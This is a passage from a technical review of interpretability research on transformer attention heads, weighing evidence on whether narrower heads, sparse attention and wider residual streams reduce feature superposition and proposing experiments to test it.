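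The percentages understate how much the loss rises compared with an ordinary transformer, because the dense baseline also has two streams. In separate runs, splitting the stream raised the loss by about 3%. Together, these figures suggest that Kronecker mixing raises the loss by about 6% in total, although the two sets of runs used different vocabularies and lengths of training. But the Kronecker model has about 3 million fewer weights than the dense one, which may account for some of its higher loss.

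Even with independent mixing, the heads are only partly isolated. The restriction applies only to the information that a head moves. In every version, queries and keys still read from all the blocks of both streams, so one head's output can affect where any later head attends. Dense MLPs also mix the blocks again after each attention layer.

Kerce and Fox present isolation as a form of interpretability by design, and call the fully independent version the most interpretable because of its structure. Their experiments test narrower claims. Removing the token stream from a trained model raised its loss by 36%, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%, so the two streams carry different information. Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16, which makes each token attend almost entirely to one other token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing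 and 27% with independent attention. They take these fairly modest increases as evidence that the models learned discrete algorithms, but the loss rose less with dense mixing than with independent attention, so isolating the heads can't explain why the increases were modest.

The best evidence that isolation separates functions comes from a test of whether heads find the noun a pronoun refers to. With independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the correct noun 48.3% of the time, while in the dense model several heads did so 25–30% of the time. Kerce and Fox did not test whether people could explain what the heads do or whether circuits became smaller, and they leave detailed circuit analysis to future work. They trained the models on grade-school teaching materials, which they think probably made clear structure easier to learn.

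### Removing connections between tokens

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so an ordinary head always receives a little information from every token open to it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a finished model and train it further to close most of these connections. They add a gate to each head for every pair of tokens. With q_i as the query at position i and k_j as the key at position j, the computation becomes

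probability that the gate is open = σ(q_i · k_j)

output at i = sum over j of (gate_ij × softmax weight_ij × v_j)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, the gate is either 0 or 1, and v_j is the value at position j. The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so the method adds no new weights and can start from the original ones.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a chosen target. The penalty on open gates automatically strengthens when the loss is under the target and weakens when it is over.

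Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 and to OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues describe the original performance as preserved, but the targets allow increases of about 0.6% and 1.8%. These are small for such a large reduction in connections. In a 64-token sequence, a GPT-2 head can connect 2,080 pairs of tokens, counting each token with itself, so keeping 0.22% of them leaves about five. A typical head therefore does nothing for most tokens. An ordinary head can't be inactive for a token because its softmax weights must add up to one, and heads with nothing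 useful to add often attend to the first token instead. This pattern almost disappeared in the later layers of the sparse GPT-2.

The sparse models also had smaller circuits. In a task that involved copying a sequence of letters, it took 61 heads to account for 90% of the original GPT-2's preference for the right answer, but only nine in the sparse version. On the other tasks, the sparse models used 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is more informative because training directly removed connections but did not penalise the number of heads.

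Drori's criticism partly applies here, because Draye and colleagues tried two ways of disabling components and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model. However, they chose components by measuring each one's effect separately, which is less likely to produce an artificial solution than searching for a set that works together.

Another test traced how features affect one another through attention. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the restricted model accounted for 80% of the effect of the features for "large" on the prediction "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Ruling out closed connections in advance also reduced the analysis time from hours to minutes.

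A circuit in the sparse model isn't necessarily one the original model used. The most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only about 40–50%. Draye and colleagues expected this because they wanted the model to reorganise itself, but the low overlap makes the sparse version more useful as a replacement for the original than as an explanation of it.

These experiments are better evidence that connections can matter independently of width than the weight-sparse models are, because the original and sparse versions of GPT-2 both have heads of width 64. They do not show that each head has only one function, because each circuit covers a single task and the nine heads that copy letters may do unrelated things on other text.

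## Whether features are packed in the head or in the residual stream

Changing a head's width can separate two features only if the head caused them to overlap. The residual stream carries features for the whole model, and many of those may overlap before any head reads them. If most of the overlap arises in the stream, a designer who wants attention heads that are easier to interpret should widen the stream and doesn't need to change d_head. If most of it arises in the heads, d_head and the number of features each head handles matter instead.

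### How much overlap to expect at each width

Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d. If we choose the axes so that the first direction lies along one of them, the cosine is one of the second direction's d coordinates. The squares of those coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 76° |
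| 64 | 0.125 | 83° |
| 128 | 0.088 | 85° |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 89° |

Most of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models combine the first and last of these widths, so two random directions overlap about 11 times as much in a head as in the residual stream.

A narrower head may hold fewer features, though. Suppose a layer has to handle 64 features, either in one head of width 64 or in four heads of width 16 with 16 features each. The wide head contains 2,016 possible pairs of features, with an average squared cosine of 1/64, for a total of 31.5. The four narrow heads contain only 480 pairs between them, with an average squared cosine of 1/16, for a total of 30. The total overlap is almost the same. It rises to 126 if a single head of width 16 has to handle all 64 features. (Random directions are a pessimistic baseline, since 16 features can fit into 16 dimensions without overlapping at all.)

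No head width removes all the overlap that is already in the residual stream. In the earlier example, the directions of features A, B and C lie 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, so they add up to zero. Queries and keys are linear functions of the stream, so if a head computes one number for each feature this way, the three numbers must also add up to zero. The head might need 1 for A and 0 for B and C, but no width makes that possible because those numbers add up to 1.

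Overlap is less of a problem when there are no more features than dimensions. If a two-dimensional stream has only two features, A and B, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the head can read along a direction perpendicular to B and pick up 87% of A's strength and nothing from B. Even with more features than dimensions, training might arrange the features so that the ones a head uses don't overlap with the rest.

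### Features that line up with a head's weights

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, found that this happens in a toy model. They extended the network from "Toy Models of Superposition" by adding an attention head:

1. Each token is a sum of features, each with a random strength.
2. One part of the network tries to recover those strengths from the token's vector.
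3. The head compares a query token with several key tokens. It should give a high score when a chosen feature is present in the query token and another chosen feature is present in the key token.
4. Training reduces the errors of both parts together, so it adjusts the features' directions and the head's weights at the same time.

To compare the head's weights with the features, Franco and colleagues split W_QK into its singular vectors. Leaving out the division by √d_head, this turns the score into a sum of at most d_head terms:

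score(i, j) = sum over k of σ_k × (u_k · x_i) × (v_k · x_j)

The directions u_k and v_k are the singular vectors, and the singular value σ_k is the strength of the term. The u's are at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. Each term works like a head of width 1 that responds to one direction in the query token and one in the key token.

Without the head, 20 features in 10 dimensions formed ten opposite pairs, one per dimension. Franco and colleagues then added a head of width 10 with a single query–key pair of features to detect. The trained head had only one large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two features in the pair. Those two features also became orthogonal to all the others, which moved into the remaining eight dimensions.

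Training had moved the packing to features that the head doesn't use. The head's own features no longer overlapped with anything, but the other 18 now shared eight dimensions, or 2.25 features per dimension instead of 2. The effect was probably much larger in a run with 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 query–key pairs. All 40 features in those pairs lined up with singular vectors and separated from the rest. If each of them took its own dimension, the other 60 had only ten dimensions left.

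Franco and colleagues derive this alignment for a single query–key pair. The best u is proportional to Σ⁻¹x, where x is the query feature and the matrix Σ describes how all the features are spread over the stream. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ turns the vector away from crowded directions, much as the head in the example above avoided B. If the features are spread evenly, u points exactly along x.

A second theorem covers two pairs, the first already aligned. If overlap between features is penalized, the best position for the second pair is at right angles to the first. The timing in a run with four pairs fits this explanation. The first singular vector settled at about step 1,500 and the second at about step 4,000, after which the second feature abruptly moved towards a right angle with the first. A language model has no explicit penalty of this kind, although its later layers must also distinguish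 between features.

Real features are spread unevenly. Franco and colleagues measured the unevenness in GPT-2 using SAE features and got values between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. Their theorem about approximate alignment applies only when this value is below about 0.2. When they built the same unevenness into the toy model, the average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75. This is weaker evidence of alignment than it sounds, because in ten dimensions even a random direction has a cosine of about 0.6 with the closest of ten perpendicular vectors.

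The toy features were also common, each present in about half of all tokens by default. Alignment persisted until each feature was present in only about one token in 25. Below that frequency, the query–key pairs occurred too seldom for the head to learn them. Superposition is most useful for rare features, so the toy model leaves out much of the range where packing should be worst.

Another limitation is that there is only one head. A layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads of width 64, which could use 768 separate query directions and 768 separate key directions, as many as the stream has dimensions. The model's 12 layers together could use 9,216 of each. The stream can't keep all of these orthogonal unless heads share features or leave dimensions unused. Splitting each head into four of width 16 would not change the totals.

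### A head with more pairs than dimensions

Head width made little difference in the toy model as long as the head had enough dimensions. Franco and colleagues used four query–key pairs and a 10-dimensional residual stream, and the features aligned with singular vectors at head widths of 10, 8, 6 and 4.

They then gave a head of width 5 between five and ten pairs to detect, again in a 10-dimensional stream. Each pair had a different target score, so some mattered more than others. The most important pairs had their own singular vectors, while the least important ones mainly shared the vector with the smallest singular value. Random directions would have spread the overlap over all the head's dimensions. The same thing happened with a head of width 10, a 20-dimensional stream and up to 20 pairs.

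A head can't distinguish features that share a singular vector. Suppose four of ten pairs of query and key features have their own singular vectors, and the other six pairs share a fifth. Any of those six query features can then produce a score with any of the six key features. Only six of these 36 combinations are correct, so up to 30 could be false matches. Someone who inspected the head would still find that four of its five singular vectors each had a clear meaning.

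This experiment is the clearest evidence that a head can cause packing by being too narrow. The residual stream had enough dimensions for ten orthogonal query features and ten orthogonal key features, but the head had room for only five of each. Franco and colleagues describe the packed features as in superposition within the head's representation space.

However, the features were free to move, so they may also have moved closer together in the residual stream. The cosines between the crowded features and their shared singular vector can help show whether they did. If six features are at right angles to one another, the squares of their cosines with any single direction add up to at most 1, so equal cosines can't exceed 0.41. Larger equal cosines would mean that the features overlapped in the stream as well.

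Ten pairs need ten dimensions, which either one head of width 10 or two heads of width 5 should provide. On this account, as in Adler's construction, dividing a fixed total key dimension into narrower heads does not reduce packing. Franco and colleagues did not test two heads, so this is an inference.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Each pair of dimensions forms a plane, and some planes rotate much faster than others. When Franco and colleagues added RoPE to the toy model, features that should match however far apart the tokens are settled in the three slowest of the five planes. A head in a real model with RoPE may therefore have less room for such features than its width suggests.

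### Evidence from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama

Nobody knows a language model's true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction. If singular vectors line up with features, and only a few of the features a head uses are present, a few terms of the sum above should account for most of the score. They call this sparse attention decomposition. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so they tested a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

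They studied 12 heads in Pythia-160M that other researchers had linked to a simple task, in which a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model must name the other as the recipient. At the start of training, many terms contributed to these heads' scores. By the end, one to four of the 64 terms were typically enough to reach the total. In a test of GPT-2 with 128 similar sentences, a few terms were also enough for most of the heads involved.

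These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the terms can be positive or negative and partly cancel. If the 64 terms were random numbers centred on zero, the three or four largest would often be enough to reach a positive total. A second measure avoids this problem by ignoring signs and comparing the average size of the terms with their average square. It also showed the scores becoming sparser during training. The trend disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so a few directions with large singular values can't explain the result.

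Trained heads therefore seem to use a few particular directions at a time. But whether a head is overcrowded depends on how many features it serves across all kinds of text, which this evidence does not show. A head could use separate dimensions for each job or reuse the same few for everything.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* gives an example of the first possibility. The researchers had a language model write descriptions of the three strongest singular vectors of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. In one head in layer 11, the second pair of singular vectors matches festival words with months, holidays and seasonal events. The first pair's query vector responds to phrases such as "from" followed by a place name, and its key vector responds to "Inc", file extensions and abbreviations such as NY and TX. The descriptions of the festival pair predicted where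 the vectors would be active with F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00. The scores for the first pair were 0.85 and 0.67, compared with 0.14 for random guessing.

The researchers warn that this method can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. They put more weight on an intervention in which setting the festival pair's singular value to zero reduced the head's attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". The head therefore seems to be polysemantic, with at least some of its functions in separate directions.

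The fact that the singular vectors are perpendicular doesn't show that the underlying features are separate, because singular vectors are perpendicular by definition. Many of the descriptions in Llama 3.2-1B scored zero, and the researchers accept that one singular vector may respond to several features or cover only part of one.

### Widening the residual stream

The evidence that a wider stream helps comes from weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues widened the model while keeping the numbers of layers and non-zero weights the same. The wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits, whereas making a model sparser at a fixed width had shrunk the circuits but raised the loss.

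One would expect this if features had been competing for space in the stream. With more dimensions, the model can give more concepts their own dimension, and each dimension needs fewer connections. Gao and colleagues still found some concepts spread over several nodes that were also used for other things. They suggest that models with millions of dimensions, like the largest SAEs, might not have this problem.

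But the wider models in the experiment also had more MLP neurons and, if their heads kept the same width, probably more heads. A wider model can also store more information with the same number of non-zero weights, because the choice of which weights are non-zero carries information too. Doubling the width gives each non-zero weight roughly four times as many possible positions, which adds about two bits per weight. This could lower the loss even if features were packed as tightly as before.

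### Readable neurons and attention channels

Some researchers now doubt that packing is as common as assumed so far. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of MLP neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on where one draws the line between one job and two.

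Other work on neurons suggests the same thing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons represent a model's features as sparsely as SAEs do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model's expert layers raised its loss by only 2.9%, though it also found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

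inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may be easy to interpret while a complete explanation keeps getting longer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In the cases they sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its contribution is the same in both cases, making "John" more likely.

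Even if each neuron represented a single feature, the heads in later layers could still read from a residual stream in which features overlap. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, all writing to a stream with 768 dimensions. That makes 48 neurons per dimension, so their output directions have to overlap.

All of these results concern MLP neurons, and there seems to be no comparable survey of attention channels. There is also reason to expect different results for channels, because an MLP applies its activation function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that an ordinary head's channels lack. The head's queries and keys can be rotated together without changing its attention scores, although RoPE allows this only within each plane. Singular vectors avoid this problem because they don't change under such rotations, but the descriptions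 of them in Llama 3.2-1B are much less complete than the surveys of neurons.

The best examples of readable attention channels come from weight-sparse models. In one such model, a single query–key channel finds an opening quotation mark. For ordinary models, researchers usually learn new features instead of reading individual channels. For example, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) rebuilt GPT-2's attention patterns from separate dictionaries of query and key features, with about 10 to 20 active per token.

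Luger and colleagues give further reasons why heads are harder to interpret than neurons. A head has high rank, combines two circuits and depends on the whole context. A head can also write in many directions, so it can contribute unrelated things at once more easily than a neuron can.

Cammarata's work on image models suggests that width might also affect how broad a layer's functions are. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to 300 times, and found that all of them were readable. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated things. If attention works the same way, a layer with less room would have broader functions rather than more mixed ones. The toy model of Franco and colleagues can't test this, because its features have no natural groupings.

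### An experiment to separate the two sources

To find out where packing happens, one would have to vary the widths of the stream and the head independently. The toy model is a good place to start because its features are known. With 20 features that form ten query–key pairs, there are four cases:

| Residual width | Head width | Where features have to overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | Nowhere |
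| 20 | 5 | In the head |
| 10 | 10 | In the stream |
| 10 | 5 | In both |

The experimenter would give the head a query feature from one pair and a key feature from another, then measure the score. Comparing the first row with the second would show how many false matches come from a narrow head, and comparing it with the third would show how many come from a narrow residual stream. A version with two heads of width 5 and a residual width of 20 would test whether splitting a wide head is worse than keeping it whole.

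One could train four language models, combining residual widths of 768 and 1,536 with head widths of 16 and 64, while keeping the MLP width and the total key dimension fixed. The wider models would have more parameters, so one would also need to compare versions with equal loss. SAE features could stand in for the true ones. For any two features that a head uses, one would measure their cosine in the residual stream and again after the head's key matrix. The comparison would have to allow for chance, since the typical cosine of random directions rises from 0.036 in 768 dimensions to 0.125 in 64. If the overlap were well above chance only after the key matrix, it would come from the head.

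A test that needs less compute would start from a trained model, freeze everything except the query and key matrices of one layer, and retrain those at greater widths. If the loss fell by more than it did after retraining at the original width, the heads had been too narrow. Any interference left when the heads were as wide as the residual stream would come from the stream. But the frozen stream would still be arranged to suit the old heads, whereas in the toy model the features and the head's weights changed together during training. The test could therefore underestimate how much wider heads would help a model trained with them from the start.

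## Whether models with narrower heads are easier to interpret

Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which researchers train several language models that differ only in head width and measure how easily people can interpret each one. The closest evidence comes from experiments on small models with different numbers of heads, and from comparisons of existing models that differ in many ways besides head width. Some researchers have varied head width itself but measured only performance, as in the synthetic-task experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*.

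### OpenAI's choice of narrow heads

Gao and colleagues gave most of their weight-sparse models heads of width 16, a quarter of the width in GPT-2 small. They found this "anecdotally to improve monosemanticity of attention heads", although it made the models run less efficiently. With a residual width of 2,048, the usual rule that the head widths add up to the residual width gives 128 heads per layer.

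They also ran an experiment with head widths of 16, 32 and 64, but it doesn't test this remark because they reported no measure of interpretability. They measured the models' loss at several learning rates, for residual widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, and published the losses as curves without numerical values.

The remark could be true for a trivial reason. Suppose that a layer has 2,048 attention channels and that one in eight, chosen at random, performs a function of its own. With heads of width 16, about 31% of the heads that do anything have exactly one function. With heads of width 64, about 0.2% do. The functions are the same in both cases, and the narrower heads only divide them into smaller groups, but a person who looked through the heads would find the narrow ones much more monosemantic.

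This regrouping would not affect their main measure of interpretability, which counts the connections between individual channels and neurons. Six channels add the same number of nodes to a circuit whether they belong to one head or to six. Narrower heads would make circuits smaller only if the extra attention patterns let the model do a task with fewer channels or connections.

The remark may also not apply to ordinary models. The models it describes have few non-zero weights, and they also generally set three-quarters of their query, key and value numbers to zero at each token. A head of width 16 therefore uses about four numbers of each kind per token on average, while an ordinary head of the same width uses all 16.

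### More heads in the Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox ran the only sweep in a language model that reports both loss and something related to interpretability. They trained Dual-Stream models with 4 to 16 heads and Kronecker mixing, which lets heads exchange information only through one weight per pair. They say the total width was fixed at 512, so the heads became narrower as their number increased.

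Their specialization score measures how much the heads' attention patterns differ. They average each head's attention pattern over many texts to get a vector a_h, and then calculate

specialization = average over all pairs of heads of (1 − cosine of a_i and a_j)

A score of 0 means all heads have the same average pattern, and a score of 1 means no two patterns overlap. They also report the entropy of the attention weights, which is lower when a head concentrates on fewer tokens. The last column of this table is not from their paper, and the text below explains it.

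| Heads | Width (512 / heads) | Validation loss | Specialization | Entropy | Specialization expected from sharper attention alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 128 | 2.86 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 2.84 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 64 | 2.82 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 42.7 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 32 | 2.80 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 0.81 |

Kerce and Fox conclude that interpretability and capability can improve together. They recommend at least 8 heads for interpretability, and a head width of at least 32, which was the narrowest they tested.

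The specialization score can rise without any change in what the heads do. If two heads each spread their attention evenly over k tokens chosen at random from n, the cosine between their patterns averages k/n, so sharper attention makes the patterns look more different. If the entropies use natural logarithms, 3.2 corresponds to attending evenly to about 25 tokens and 2.1 to about 8. This would reduce the average cosine from 0.58 to about 0.19 and raise the score from 0.42 to 0.81. The last column applies the same calculation to each row, and the results are close to the real scores. The calculation is rough, because real heads don't choose tokens at random and the score uses averaged patterns, but it suggests that the two trends may be the same result.

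Even a high score would not show that each head has one job. A head with three unrelated jobs still has only one average pattern, which may look nothing like the other heads' patterns. Averaging over texts also hides what makes many heads useful. A head that matches names and another that matches brackets could have similar averages, because the positions each attends to change from text to text. The score also leaves out the OV circuit, so two heads that attend to the previous token count as duplicates even if they move different information. Kerce and Fox's pronoun test comes closer to measuring what a head does, but they used it to compare mixing strategies, not numbers of heads.

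The fall in loss is also hard to attribute to head width, because using more heads loosens Kronecker mixing's restriction on how information can move. Each mixing matrix grows from 16 weights with 4 heads to 256 with 16, although this adds only about 2,900 weights to a six-layer model. With 512 heads of width 1, Kronecker mixing would be the same as dense mixing. The sweep lowered the loss by 0.06, the same as the difference between Kronecker and dense mixing in the paper's other experiments.

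The paper's description of the models is also inconsistent. A width of 512 doesn't divide evenly into 6 or 12 heads, and the base model's width of 516 doesn't divide evenly into 8 or 16, so the five models can't all have been 512 wide or all 516 wide. More seriously, the paper gives a loss of 2.48 in the comparison of mixing strategies and 2.84 in the sweep for what appears to be the same model (6 heads, Kronecker mixing, a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens and three passes through the data). This unexplained gap is six times as large as the whole effect of changing the number of heads.

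### When heads specialize

Some theoretical work describes how heads come to differ from one another. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied a layer that must find one token in a sequence. Every token contains random noise, but the one to find also contains a signal made from a few hidden directions. Each head learns a single vector and attends to the tokens that match it, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

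In one version, the signal has two directions. The first is always positive, while the second is positive in half the sequences and negative in the others. Training goes through two phases:

1. All the heads quickly align with the constant direction, so they do the same thing.
2. The heads later separate along the direction that changes sign, which allows different heads to respond to its positive and negative forms.

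With tokens of 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to learn the constant direction after about 1 unit of training time but separated only after about 10 units. The delay before the second phase grows with the logarithm of the number of dimensions. In versions with more directions, the heads learn them one after another.

Extra heads can harm this model because softmax forces every head to attend to something, so a head that has not found a useful direction adds noise to the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that softmax is generally not the best choice here, and study alternatives that let a head switch off, including one that adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator. Gao and colleagues used the same change in some of their weight-sparse models and found that it led to cleaner attention circuits with little effect on the loss.

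In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small BERT models on datasets of different sizes. They measured specialization by how well the best heads linked each word to its grammatical parent. This ability appeared abruptly once the dataset was large enough.

They then analyzed the same kind of token-finding task as Sagitova and colleagues. With little data and a weak penalty on large weights, the heads became different because each fitted accidental details of the training sequences, and none learned any of the separate hidden directions. With more data, the heads learned the hidden directions in order from strongest to weakest.

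This is a clear case of heads that differ from one another without having useful specialities, and a score based only on differences between heads could not detect that the specialities aren't useful. It probably doesn't explain the Dual-Stream results, since the models with more distinct heads also did slightly better on new text. But it means a comparison of head widths could depend on how much data the models were trained on. If narrow heads specialize earlier than wide ones, they will look more interpretable in a short training run even if the difference disappears with more training.

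In both theories, each head learns one vector, which makes it equivalent to a head of width 1. The results therefore concern the number of heads, not their width. They suggest that adding heads helps while there are still directions to learn, and that any further heads may be redundant.

### Two, three and four heads in an addition model

An early experiment shows both problems in a model small enough to understand. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The model has to output the leftmost digit of the answer first, so it can't start from the right and carry as people do. To find each digit, it needs the sum of the two digits in that column and any carry from the columns to the right.

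With three heads, the model divided this work clearly. To predict the thousands digit, for example:

1. One head attends to the thousands column and finds the last digit of its sum, which has ten possible values.
2. Another attends to the hundreds column and finds whether it produces a carry, adds up to exactly 9, or does neither.
3. The third attends to the tens column and finds whether it produces a carry. This matters only when the hundreds column adds up to 9.
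4. The MLP combines the three results. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez believe that the MLP has memorised the answer for each, though they did not test this.

Removing heads supported part of this account. On questions without carries, removing the head that adds digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

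Models with two or four heads also learned to add but were harder to interpret. In the two-head model, one head attended to several pairs of digits, which suggests that it had several tasks. In the four-head model, two heads had identical attention patterns, but removing either one raised the loss, so neither was redundant. Quirke and Barez suggest that these two heads were splitting one task. Having too few heads or too many can therefore make a model harder to interpret.

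Three heads suit this task because each digit depends mainly on three columns. Relying on three columns causes errors when a carry has to pass through more, as in 445 + 555. No single number of heads suits a language model in the same way, because it performs many functions of different sizes. Extra heads don't always make a model harder to interpret. In the farthest-point task of Amsel and colleagues, up to 64 full-width heads in one layer all learned the same clear function.

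The evidence for the two-head and four-head models is limited. Quirke and Barez judged them mostly by their attention patterns, and two heads with the same pattern could still move different information. They chose the three-head model because its pattern showed the clearest separation. Their list of key settings includes the number of heads but not their width, so it isn't clear whether the models with more heads had narrower ones. Even a one-head model can be hard to interpret, and *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses one that does two-digit addition to illustrate this difficulty with ordinary attention.

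### Grouped-query attention in Qwen2.5 and Pythia

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia language models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention, where groups of heads share keys and values. Heads in models of similar size have the same width in both families, 64 in the smallest pair and 128 in the others, so the comparison concerns sharing, not width. It is still relevant because sharing makes a layer's heads less independent.

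Venkatesh removed heads in order of importance and counted how many it took to cause 80% of the possible damage on a task. A low count means the task depends on few heads.

| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person who receives something | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue a repeated sequence (induction) | – | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
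| Recall facts that every model in the family knows | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall facts that the individual model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(Pythia-160M could not do the induction task.)

Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is. The important heads in Qwen2.5 also stayed the same when the set of facts changed, but those in the two larger Pythia models did not. If Venkatesh is right, most large models may be easier to analyze than people expect, because they use similar forms of sharing.

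The counts are not directly comparable, however. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has 12 query heads but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set affects six query heads. If the six removals on the induction task all affected different sets, they disabled 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. The difference in factual recall remains after this adjustment, since the single removal in Qwen2.5-1.5B affects six query heads, compared with 50 in Pythia-1.4B.

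A more serious concern is that in the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Every later layer depends on what the first one adds to the residual stream, so removing half of its values, or a quarter in the 7B model, might damage almost anything the model does. That would explain why the same head matters for both easy and hard facts. Venkatesh removed heads in other layers as a control and found little damage, but this shows only that the first layer is unusually important. A better control would be to remove the same head and measure the loss on unrelated text.

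Even when a task is concentrated in a few heads, those heads may also do other jobs. For example, if a single set of keys and values is essential for both naming people and recalling facts, each task is easy to locate, but the heads that use it may be highly polysemantic. Kadem and Zheng make a related, more general point that removing a head can show that it is important but not what it does.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the model families also differ in training data, tokenizers and training methods, and that only matched models could isolate the effect of sharing. The fact-recall prompts differed too, with questions and answers for Qwen2.5 and sentences to complete for Pythia. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of removals the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed for factual recall, with one in the table and eight in the text. The claim that recall abruptly collapses to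 a single bottleneck in larger models partly depends on the figure of eight.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a different measure, an estimate of how many connections between a model's parts share responsibility for a behaviour. For the task of naming the recipient, the figure was about 51 in GPT-2, 331 in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,018 in Qwen3-4B. The circuits were therefore less concentrated in Llama and Qwen, which use grouped-query attention, than in GPT-2, which does not. Those two models are also much larger and have far more connections, so this doesn't show that grouped-query attention spreads circuits out. But the pattern in Venkatesh's results does depend on which models are compared and how.

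*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) counts heads with recognisable functions in three models that have 144 or 384 heads each. The share was between 17% and 19% in all three. The method examined only the top 30 heads in the smaller models and the top 80 in the larger one, about 21% in each case, so the share could not have been much higher. The similar shares are therefore weak evidence that adding heads leaves the proportion that specialise unchanged. A second procedure gave the same range. The extra heads came with a larger model and not from dividing a fixed width more finely, so this comparison doesn't test narrower heads either.

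### A sweep that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would be to train models that differ only in how they divide the same total attention width among heads. With GPT-2 small's residual width of 768, each layer could have 6 heads of width 128, 12 of 64, 24 of 32, 48 of 16 or 96 of 8. All five designs have the same number of parameters and the same total key dimension. The number of layers, the MLPs, the data and the order of training examples should also be the same. The learning rate should be chosen separately for each design, and each would need several training runs with different random starting weights because the differences could be small.

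In these models, the number of heads rises whenever their width falls. Two extra designs, with 12 heads of width 16 and 48 heads of width 64, would help separate the effects of number and width. The first differs from the standard design of 12 heads of width 64 only in width, and from the design with 48 heads of width 16 only in number. The extra designs have different parameter counts, so they can't replace the main comparison.

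The models should also have equal loss, since a weaker model might look simpler only because it has learned less. One could compare checkpoints that reach the same loss. But Gao and colleagues found that training on more data generally made their pruned circuits larger even as it lowered the loss, so a model that needed longer to reach the target might have larger circuits for that reason alone. A fair test would compare the models both at equal loss and after equal amounts of training. Comparing them at several points would also show whether heads of some widths merely specialize earlier.

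Several existing measures could assess the models, but most of them would favour one width unless the experimenters adjusted them:

| What to measure | Possible method | Adjustment for head width |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each head has one job | Remove the head and see which kinds of distinction the model loses | Compare each effect with the head's total effect |
| Whether people can describe the head | Write descriptions of its singular vectors and test them on new text | Describe the same fraction of each head's vectors |
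| Whether each job has one head | Count what must go to cause 80% damage | Count both heads and dimensions |
| Whether circuits are small | Prune the model to one task and count connections | Use the same standard of faithfulness |
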